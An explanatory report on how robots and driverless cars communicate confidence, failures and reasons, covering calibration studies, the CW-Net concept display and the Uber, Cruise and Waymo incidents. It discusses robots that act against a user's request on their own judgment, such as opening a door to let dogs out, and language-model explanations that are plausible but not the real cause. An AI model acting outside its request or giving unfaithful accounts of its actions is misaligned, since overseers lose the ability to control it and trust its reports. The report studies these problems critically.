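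Pharmer and colleagues call the confidence measure valid, and it ranked the scenarios correctly. But its values were too high for hard scenarios and much too low for easy ones, with an expected calibration error of about 10 percentage points. Students who saw "75%" next to advice that was always right had little reason to rely on that advice more.

The table suggests two other explanations. Students in both groups followed the aid less in hard scenarios, so they may already have known which ones were hard. Even in hard scenarios, the aid was right more than half the time, so a student who did not know which way to turn should have followed it at every level of confidence shown. A confidence value can improve a decision only if it sometimes changes which option is best. In the recovery example, 0.95 and 0.80 lead to different actions, but 0.80 and 0.70 lead to the same one.

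*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports the opposite result for a machine that classified images. Its confidence scores, which came from a learned self-assessment, matched its accuracy more closely than the classifier's own probabilities did. People's trust rose by about 34 per cent in one round of experiments and 52 per cent in another, and they over-relied and under-relied on the machine less often. But the machine also chose when to ask people for help, so the scores may not explain all of the improvement.

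In Conlon and colleagues' online study, people could not see most of the craters, and the robot's confidence told them something about the ground ahead. Pharmer's students could see both ships. Confidence is probably most useful to an operator who cannot judge the difficulty of the task for herself, which unfortunately also makes it hard for her to notice when the confidence is wrong. It would help to give her the decision along with the number:

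"80% chance of freeing the wheel myself. You require 90%. Please send help."

### What to report after a failure

Once a recovery has failed, the person who comes to help may know nothing about robots. Das, Banerjee and Chernova studied what such people need to hear. As Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, summarise their work, explanations that include the context of the failure and a history of the robot's actions help non-experts identify the problem. For instance, "I can't open the door" leaves a technician to guess at the lock, the handle or the robot's arm. She could start in the right place if the robot reported:

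"I unlocked the door and turned the handle, but the door moved only 2 cm. Something may be blocking it from the other side."

The history rules out the lock and the handle, and the context suggests that the problem is on the other side of the door. This information also protects against misdiagnoses like the one people made when a robot could not detect a screw because the bin was empty.

Lee and colleagues studied robots that respond to a problem by doing something other than what the person asked. They call this "repair", though it doesn't involve mending the robot's hardware. In an online study, 162 people each received one of six stories about a household robot that could not carry out a request, and judged four versions of it. In one story, the user wanted groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household had told the robot not to use the counter, so the robot put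 them on the table.

| What the robot did | Responses calling its behaviour appropriate | Responses calling its explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, without explanation | 25% | 14% |
| Acted, and named the type of conflict | 48% | 58% |
| Acted, and gave the reason for the conflict | 68% | 83% |
| Acted, and also gave the reason for its action | 77% | 93% |

People clearly preferred a robot that tried something and explained itself. The last three rows all describe the same action, yet many more people approved of it when the explanation was fuller. That is reassuring if the action was sensible, but otherwise alarming.

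In one story, the user asked the robot to walk the dogs. The robot could not, so it opened the back door to let them play outside. Sixty-five per cent of participants judged this inappropriate, because the dogs could run off and the open door left the house unprotected. In the groceries story, only 11 per cent objected.

Lee and colleagues then had 24 people interact with a real robot in scenarios involving risks to safety, risks to privacy, or extra work for the user. Of the eight given the safety scenario, seven considered the risk severe, and five thought the robot should avoid making its own repairs in such situations. One of them wanted the robot to stop before something bad happened, even if this made it less efficient. The sample is small, and the scenarios were set in a household, whereas stopping could itself be dangerous on a wind platform. Still, the results support forbidding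 some recoveries outright, however confident the robot is. Its confidence may cover only whether a recovery will achieve its goal, such as getting the dogs outside by opening the back door, and not the risks the recovery creates.

A robot may also refuse a request because something else is more urgent. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game on a computer with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Their trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but recovered better over time when the robot gave an explanation.

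An explanation may not increase trust in the first moments after a refusal, when an operator is most tempted to override the robot. If the robot has a good reason to refuse, such as a person trapped in another room, its first message should make clear the consequences of overriding it. If it refused because of a faulty sensor, the operator should keep trusting it less until someone replaces the sensor.

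### Should a robot report a problem it has already solved?

Suppose the robot on the wind platform loses its laser scanner for four seconds, restarts it and drives on. The operator has nothing to fix. If the robot sends her a message about it, she has to read it, perhaps while another robot needs her attention. If such messages came often, she would learn to ignore them. She might also distrust a robot that is handling its faults well, and take over when she shouldn't.

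If a robot doesn't report its successful recoveries, people can miss a developing fault. A scanner that restarts once a month is probably fine, while one that has restarted five times today may be about to fail permanently. Each recovery looks equally successful to the robot, so only the count distinguishes the two cases. People also need a record of successful recoveries to check the robot's confidence that it can recover. A record of failures alone would make every robot seem unable to recover, and a record of only the failures people happened to notice would be little better.

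Some recoveries also leave the robot worse off. After switching to a spare scanner, it continues as before, but the next scanner fault will end the mission. The operator might accept that risk on the way home but not at the start of a six-hour inspection. She also needs to know when the robot has recovered by changing the task, as the household robot did with the dogs, because an outcome the robot classifies as a success may create a new problem for her.

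The robot should therefore log every recovery, along with the confidence it stated beforehand and what happened. It should tell the operator at once if the recovery used up a spare, changed the route or the task, or was one of several in a short time. The report of the four-second restart can wait for the maintainer, unless the robot was moving near people at the time. In that case, somebody should find out why it didn't stop when it couldn't see.

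## A driverless car that names its reasons: is the stated reason the real one?

Counting a robot's successes lets an operator check its stated confidence but not its stated reasons, because a car can brake at the right moment for the wrong reason. The problem is worst with neural networks, which don't store readable beliefs and plans like those the nuclear rover's Explainer would look up.

Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional built the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, to get reasons out of such a network while it drives. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the final paper in September 2026. CW-Net displays phrases such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". It makes the named causes part of the decision, whereas the underwater vehicle's surrogate model worked outside the vehicle's own software.

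### Putting the reasons inside the planner

A learned planner of this kind first turns data from cameras and laser scanners into a summary of the scene, a set of numbers that a person can't read. It also generates several possible trajectories, and the final stage scores these and picks the best.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers put a "concept classifier" in the middle of this process. It converts the summary into a value for each concept, and the final stage has to use those values when deciding what the car should do.

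A much simplified planner shows why this matters. Suppose it can only continue or stop, and c is its value for "approaching stopped vehicle", from 0 to 1. It scores the two options as follows:

continue = 10 − 12c
stop = 4

If c is 0.9, continuing scores −0.8 and the car stops. If c is 0.2, continuing scores 7.6 and the car drives on. The choice changes at c = 0.5. CW-Net's final stage is far more complicated, but it also uses the values behind the display to compute the score.

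A commentary generated afterwards has no such connection. The planner scores the trajectories directly from its unreadable summary, and a second program picks a phrase that fits what the car did. Changing the phrase would not change how the car moves. Tomov (2026), writing for Motional in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, makes this contrast and warns that natural-language explanations may be understandable without being accurate.

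MIT News reports that the classifier's training data contained 130 million scenes, each labelled with several concepts, while the preprint's figures range from 70.5 million to 423 million. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding concepts would not make the car drive worse. In benchmarks, its driving performance differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent.

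### The cone, the cyclist and the parked cars

Motional put CW-Net in a test car with an experienced safety driver behind the wheel. The car used an early, experimental planner with known gaps, which made it useful for studying explanations, but the test does not reliably show how often a finished product would behave like this.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. CW-Net's display gave a stopped vehicle as the reason, although there wasn't one. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped. Tomov attributes this to the planner "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data. A driver who blamed the cone would expect the car to brake suddenly at roadworks and would relax on a clear road, where it could also brake suddenly.

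In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but became more cautious when the display showed a low value for the cyclist concept. Later analysis found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the experimental planner to use data about cyclists. The planner chose trajectories that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency braking system overrode them.

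The display was useful here, but it didn't give the real reason for the stop. It showed only that the cyclist had little influence on the planner, and investigators had to find out about the emergency brake themselves. Tomov's general claim that a concept triggers the car's braking is therefore too strong.

An engineer who knew how the planner was set up could also have warned the driver before the test that the planner ignored cyclists. That warning would have been earlier and clearer than a low number on a screen. A display like this is more useful for problems nobody knows about, such as the imaginary vehicle.

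The car also stopped repeatedly near parked cars. For these stops, Kenny and colleagues used a different version of CW-Net, which ran in parallel with the planner's decision instead of feeding into it. Its stated reason therefore deserves less weight than the reasons from the main version. Both versions could display the same phrase, so a driver would need to know which one was running.

### Change the reason and see what the car does

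To test whether an explanation is faithful, engineers can change the stated cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

Removing the cone was a test of this kind, but it tested the driver's theory rather than the reason CW-Net reported. The car stopped even without the cone. To test CW-Net's reason, engineers could replay the recorded sensor data through the planner with the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" set to zero and see which trajectory it selects. The car doesn't have to move, so this puts nobody at risk.

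They should do it both with and without the cone, since a stop can have two causes that are each enough by themselves.

| Value at zero, cone present | Value at zero, cone removed | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Continues | The stopped-vehicle value caused the stops |
| Stops | Continues | With the cone there, either cause was enough |
| Stops | Stops | Some other cause was enough |

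In the second row, CW-Net's stated reason would be real, but the driver would also have been partly right. Removing the cone would not have shown this.

A test that changes a value only slightly can miss that value's influence. In the simplified planner, lowering c from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the score for continuing from −0.8 to 2.8, but the car stays stopped because continuing needs a score of 4. A tester who looked only at the car's choice might wrongly conclude that c had no influence, so testers should compare scores as well as choices. They should also change a few values that the explanation did not mention. If those changes affect the decision just as much, the explanation has left out something important.

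Setting one concept to zero can also create a scene unlike any in the training data. If cones and stopped vehicles usually appear together at roadworks, a network may learn them as a single pattern, and its response to one without the other may mean little. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists such entangled concepts as a common problem in the field and describes the effectiveness of human interventions on these models as an open question.

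### The value may be real and its name wrong

Changing a value shows whether it affects the decision, but not whether its name describes what it detects. Suppose the classifier's output for "approaching stopped vehicle" actually rises whenever the kerb bends in a certain way. Setting that output to zero would still make the car drive on instead of stopping, so the explanation would pass the test. The driver would still have the wrong idea of when the car will stop next.

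This leaves some doubt about the cone. The planner may have been acting as though a vehicle were ahead, as Tomov believes, or the classifier may have labeled some other pattern "stopped vehicle". To find out which, engineers would have to collect many scenes with and without stopped vehicles, including empty roads that resemble the test site, and see which ones raise the value.

The usual measure of how well a classifier's labels match reality is the F1 score. It combines precision P, the share of its detections that are right, with recall R, the share of real cases it detects:

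F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.62. Some of the scores in Kenny and colleagues' preprint were weak. The score for bicycles was 0.00, so the classifier correctly detected practically none.

That may not be due to a fault in the classifier. It reads the planner's internal summary, which will contain little about cyclists if the planner receives no data about them. But the display would look the same if the summary did include the cyclist and the classifier failed to detect it. A low value is therefore weak evidence about what the planner has missed, though it is still a good reason for a driver to be careful.

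Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that the concepts such models learn also encode information beyond what their names describe, a problem known as leakage. For example, a network might output 0.90 for a stopped vehicle on a dry road and 0.91 on a wet one. If the final stage learns to use the difference, it is reacting to the wet road, but the driver reads only about a vehicle. Mahinpei and colleagues found that natural ways of preventing leakage do not fully work, and that leakage makes the model's predictions misleading to interpret.

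Training CW-Net to imitate another planner could encourage this. If the original planner reacts to wet roads and the list has no concept for them, CW-Net could keep imitating it by encoding that information in the other values. The difference of less than 1 per cent in driving performance could therefore mean either that the listed concepts cover nearly everything that matters or that their values also carry other information. Engineers could investigate by rounding every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final stage, which would erase the difference between 0.90 and 0.91. If the car then drove much worse, the named concepts would not be the whole reason for its decisions, though some of the decline might come from discarding real uncertainty about whether a concept applies.

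### Causes that are not on the list

CW-Net can only name concepts that its designers chose. If a mattress on the road makes the planner brake and there is no concept for debris, the display will still show the listed concepts with the highest values. Like the underwater chat interface MIRIAM, CW-Net should be able to report that nothing on its list fits. Its designers could have the software set each concept to zero in turn and show this message if the planner's choice never changes. The message would also appear when two concepts were each enough to cause the choice, so the software would have to test combinations as well.

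Some causes of the car's behavior lie outside the stage that uses the concepts. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case from their road tests because the trajectory generator, not the stated concept, had caused the braking. If the generator offers only trajectories that slow down, the car will brake however the final stage scores them. The concepts may correctly explain why the car braked gently rather than hard, but they don't explain why it braked at all.

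The emergency brake is further away still, since it is not part of the planner. Whenever it overrides the planner, the planner's reasons no longer explain what the car is doing, and the display should stop presenting them as if they did. For the cyclist, the car could report:

"Emergency brake stopped the car. Planned path would have hit the cyclist. Be ready to brake."

This needs no concept layer, because the software would only have to compare the planned trajectory with the position of the cyclist the perception system had already detected. It is also more useful to the driver than a low value for "close to cyclist", because it makes clear that the last safeguard has just been used.

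### Did people predict the car better?

Even when the stated reason is the real one, it still has to help someone. In Kenny and colleagues' preprint, a study with 120 participants measured how far people agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about the car. That is different from measuring whether they could predict what the car would do, since someone can learn that the cone was not to blame and still not know where the car will stop next.

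The two studies in the *Nature* paper measured how well people predicted the car's behaviour, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. One tested 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other analysed results from 99 people and compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. The researchers reported that people made better predictions with the concepts, including during surprising events, and MIT News describes the improvement as significant.

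The comparison with speed and steering is sensible because it shows that the benefit did not come merely from having something extra to look at. But it does not show whether the benefit depended on the explanations being faithful. A commentary written afterwards might also have helped people predict what the car would do in ordinary traffic, where the plausible reason is usually the real one. A study could settle this by giving one group CW-Net's concepts and another a fluent commentary, and including cases like the cyclist, where the two disagree.

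The recordings in the 99-person study also came from a car driven by a person on public roads, so participants did not see the planner make driving mistakes and could not brake. It is not known whether CW-Net prevents crashes. The Rundown reports that the researchers consider it a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres for each second its driver spends reading.

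Engineers are under less time pressure because they can study the concept values after the drive, form a theory about the cause, and test it, as they did with the cone. A display that is too slow for a driver could still help them repair the planner before anyone else rides in the car.

### When a language model writes the reason

A language model or vision-language model can describe a car's behaviour in full sentences, answer follow-up questions and mention objects, such as a mattress, that aren't on any predefined list of concepts. But if it receives only the video and the car's movements, it has to infer the car's reason from outside, as a passenger would. In the cyclist test, the natural explanation would have been "I stopped for the cyclist," which is the same wrong assumption the safety driver made.

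Suppose a car stops for 100 cyclists. The planner responds properly to 90 of them, and the emergency brake saves the other 10. A language model that writes "I stopped for the cyclist" every time is right in 90 per cent of cases, but the driver can't use its explanations to identify the 10 dangerous cases because they are all the same.

Suppose a concept display shows a low value in 8 of the 10 dangerous stops and, by mistake, in 9 of the 90 good ones.

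| Display | Stops | Of which dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value for cyclist | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| High value for cyclist | 83 | 2 | 2% |

The display is far more useful than the language model, even though it is wrong 11 times and the model 10 times. This is because what the display shows differs between good stops and dangerous ones.

The stated reason can also be worse than none. A driver who gets no reason knows that she doesn't know why the car stopped, and may keep her foot near the brake. If she reads "I stopped for the cyclist", she has grounds to relax, and each further stop seems to confirm them. She learns to trust the planner in the very situation it can't handle. A bare status report, such as "Stopped", would at least not make her less cautious.

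Drivers may find a true reason less persuasive than a false one. If the display shows "Approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road, a driver might take it for a display fault and ignore it. Wording such as "The planner is reacting as if a vehicle had stopped ahead" could help, because it describes the same value but also makes sense to someone who can see that the road is clear.

Engineers can test a language model's explanations in the same way as CW-Net's. They could edit the cone out of the video that the language model receives, while giving the planner the original data. If the explanation changes from "I stopped for the cone" to "I stopped for the junction" but the car behaves the same, the language model was basing its explanation on the video rather than on the planner's decision.

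Another test is to cause a fault on purpose and ask the car for the reason. The answer needs two scores, one for finding the root cause and one for leaving out false information. If the emergency brake stopped the car and the planner never slowed, the answer "The emergency brake stopped the car after the planner slowed for the cyclist" would pass on the first score and fail on the second. A system that always answered "I don't know" would get zero on the first and a perfect score on the second. Including false information is often the worse failure for a driver, because a partly correct answer is harder to doubt.

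It would be safer to let the language model choose the words but not the reason. Other software would supply the facts, such as the concept values, the planned trajectory and any action by the emergency brake, and would reject a sentence that gave any other cause. The driver would then not be told about the mattress unless another part of the car had detected it. Engineers could still ask the language model about the mattress afterwards and treat its answer as a theory to test.

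## Three road incidents: what the vehicles did not report, or reported too often

A driver can use a display like CW-Net's only if the reason appears while she can still act on it. The records of three incidents on American roads show how this condition can fail, because they cover both what the vehicle's software had registered and what people learned from it.

### Tempe, 2018: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

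On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental software was driving a modified Volvo SUV around a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at 63 km/h when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's log to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

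| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
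| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software tracked her for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, although several seconds of those positions would have shown her walking steadily towards the car's lane.

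The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for a full second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but she received no alert when the delay began.

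Once the delay was over, the car would brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It therefore sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when it was less than 4 metres from the woman. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, had looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

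For the operator to stop the car in time, a collision alert would have had to sound about 4.1 seconds before impact. This estimate assumes a speed of 20 m/s and braking of 9 m/s², which is about what the Tempe police worked out for that road. The car needed 20² ÷ (2 × 9), or about 22 metres, to stop, and it covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, so full braking had to start at least 1.1 seconds before impact. The other 3 seconds are the operator's reaction time, based on how long she took to take control nineteen minutes earlier, when an alert warned her that the software was disengaging. But 4.1 seconds before impact, the software's data showed a stationary vehicle outside the car's path, so it had no collision to report.

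Without the one-second delay, the alert would still have come only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for most people to react but not too late for automatic braking. Uber's software switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance, but they suggest that automatic braking could have saved her when it was too late for any message to do so.

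From 5.2 seconds before impact, the software could truthfully have reported to the operator, "Object ahead on the left, can't identify it." This might have made her look up in time. But if the software reclassified objects every few minutes on an ordinary trip, she would soon have learned to ignore such messages. It would have been safer for the car to slow down whenever it could not identify an object beside its lane.

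The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact. It described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked on operators, although cameras recorded them.

Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake hard even when braking could only soften a crash. The company also kept Volvo's braking switched on, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. These changes made the software detect more and the car depend less on the operator, but none gave her more reasons for the car's behaviour.

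### San Francisco, October 2023: a collision in the wrong place

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, moved off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath.

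Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent carried out a technical analysis. Stanford CIS (2024) objected that the technical analysis was heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The published part still gives a detailed timeline.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
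|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a fault state and an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The software could have avoided hitting her by braking only if it had commanded the brakes by the moment she landed in the lane. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

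The software registered a collision but put it in the wrong place. Just before impact, the laser scanners it relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. Its tracking data put her beside the car, so it recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact only made the car pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

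Even when the car finally stopped, it did so because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction, and not because it had detected a person. If it had explained each action, the car could have reported "Side collision, pulling over" and then "Wheel speed fault, stopping". Both explanations would have been faithful, but an operator might have sent a mechanic because neither mentioned a person.

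The car sent a recording to Cruise's remote staff in Arizona within seconds. According to Cruise's interview notes, which Quinn Emanuel could not verify, one remote worker saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, so neither could have prevented the dragging, even with a clearer message. If the car had been programmed to stay still after any collision until a person had looked through its cameras, the remote staff could have spotted her feet.

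### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

The car's software never registered that a person was underneath. At 3:45 the next morning, Cruise's director of systems integrity posted on an internal channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman under it. More than 100 employees had this information before the company briefed regulators later that day.

The car's log was good, but nobody in charge was looking at it. Although the full video was available at 2:14 a.m., Cruise's system notified nobody until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. A contractor at the scene had also photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled.

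That morning, Cruise staff met online with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They tried to play the 45-second video and planned to answer questions about it. The connection kept failing, the regulators did not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had a similar meeting an hour later. The DMV maintains that Cruise did not show it the dragging. Meanwhile, Cruise's press team continued to tell journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

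Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened. But even a recording that plays properly needs an explanation. Regulators watching nine camera views at once for 45 seconds could easily miss what happened in one of them, which Cruise could have told them in a sentence.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. An hour later it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the rules required details of what happened after a crash. On 10 October, a paralegal filed a second report that no lawyer had reviewed. It repeated the account and stated that there were no updates. Only the third report, on 3 November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward.

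Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It also agreed to a $1.5 million penalty in a settlement with NHTSA, which had discovered the omission by watching the video. The chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

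Full disclosure could have protected other people after the woman was injured. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix, and two executives decided against it. Regulators with the full facts could have taken the fleet off the road that same day, but the DMV did not suspend Cruise's driverless permit until 24 October. The company already had the information its regulators lacked, so better sensors or explanation software would not have solved this problem.

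### San Francisco, December 2025: too many requests for help

Cruise's car should have stopped and waited for a person. Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis did exactly that, and the waiting caused the trouble.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed several of them in the middle of the street with their hazard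 lights flashing.

The first time given below comes from ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and the others come from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which is based largely on the mayor's text messages.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The power fails |
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells a newspaper that its cars are still serving the city |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
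| 6:00 p.m. | Waymo pauses its service |
| Before 7:00 p.m. | Waymo clears the locations the mayor has reported |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive texts the mayor that they are clear |

Unlike Uber's software, Waymo's had detected what mattered and had a suitable rule for it. Waymo had added the request for confirmation as an extra precaution early on, when it had fewer cars.

At a later city hearing, Waymo said about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for its whole global fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The same report says people had reported 63 cars stopped in intersections, and that cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. The difference matters because extra staff can shorten a backlog but can't answer requests that don't reach them.

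Other figures suggest a larger disruption. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary of Fast Company magazine's review of city documents, lists nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

### How the queue grows

According to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Even if all 70 workers had handled only those cars, there would have been more than 11 cars per worker.

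Suppose 20 of the workers could help cars in San Francisco and each request took 2 minutes. They could answer 20 ÷ 2 = 10 requests a minute. If 15 arrived every minute, the queue would grow by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars would be waiting, and the next car to send a request would wait 150 ÷ 10 = 15 minutes for an answer.

This would have been hard to predict from the average load. Spread over the five hours or so before Waymo paused its service, 7,000 crossings come to about 24 a minute. If cars asked for confirmation at one crossing in ten, staff would receive 2.4 requests a minute, which they could answer easily. Keeping up would be harder if traffic had hemmed the cars in and each request took 10 minutes to resolve.

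| Requests per minute | Minutes per request | Most the staff can answer per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Next car's wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2 | 10 | 0 | None |
| 15 | 2 | 10 | 150 | 15 minutes |
| 2.4 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 6 minutes |

The request rates, handling times and staff numbers are invented, but the mechanism is real. Waiting cars slow the traffic, slower traffic makes each request harder to resolve, and the queue lengthens. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

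A company that staffs for ordinary days assumes that its cars will run into difficulty at different times. In a power cut, hundreds of cars send requests for help at once for the same reason, which can overwhelm the staff even if each request is sensible on its own.

Because every car faces the same uncertainty, one answer can resolve it for all of them. Waymo took roughly this approach in its main change, announcing that it would send the fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for firefighters and police.

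Fewer checks bring a different risk, because police often direct traffic by hand when signals fail. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a May 2026 crash at a junction where officers were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped as instructed, but rolled forward into another vehicle after passing traffic briefly hid the officer. As with Uber's car, the software seems to have lost track of something it had already observed. It probably registered no uncertainty that it could have reported, because the junction looked clear.

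### When standing still is not safe

Stopping and asking was a reasonable default when Waymo had a few cars on quiet streets, but cars that did this in a junction during an emergency blocked fire engines. It would be better for a car to clear the junction before asking, and to pull over if no answer came within, say, 30 seconds. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one.

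Yet Cruise's car injured the woman underneath it by pulling over. No manoeuvre is safe in every case, so the software has to choose one based on what it has detected. The car should stay still if it has registered any collision with a person, but move out of the way if it is only unsure about a traffic light.

Better reports could have helped the city even if every car had behaved the same. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on those calls. A live map of stopped cars, with an estimate of when each would move, could have replaced many of them. The dispatchers needed a status report much more than an explanation, because a fire crew behind a stopped car mainly needs to know how to get it moved. At the hearing, Waymo took responsibility for having been so hard to reach.

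Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for such failures. In the same article, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could cut power, phone service and roads at the same time.

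### More of the same in 2026, and the opposite

Waymo cars were involved in another gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews.

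On 18 November, heavy rain flooded some San Francisco streets, and Waymo paused its service there after cars stopped in junctions and in the road. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that a Waymo car in San Antonio had earlier driven into a flooded road, which led to a recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles in May. A car that can't judge the depth of the water may be wrong to stop or to drive on, so its operator needs the report before the car reaches the flood.

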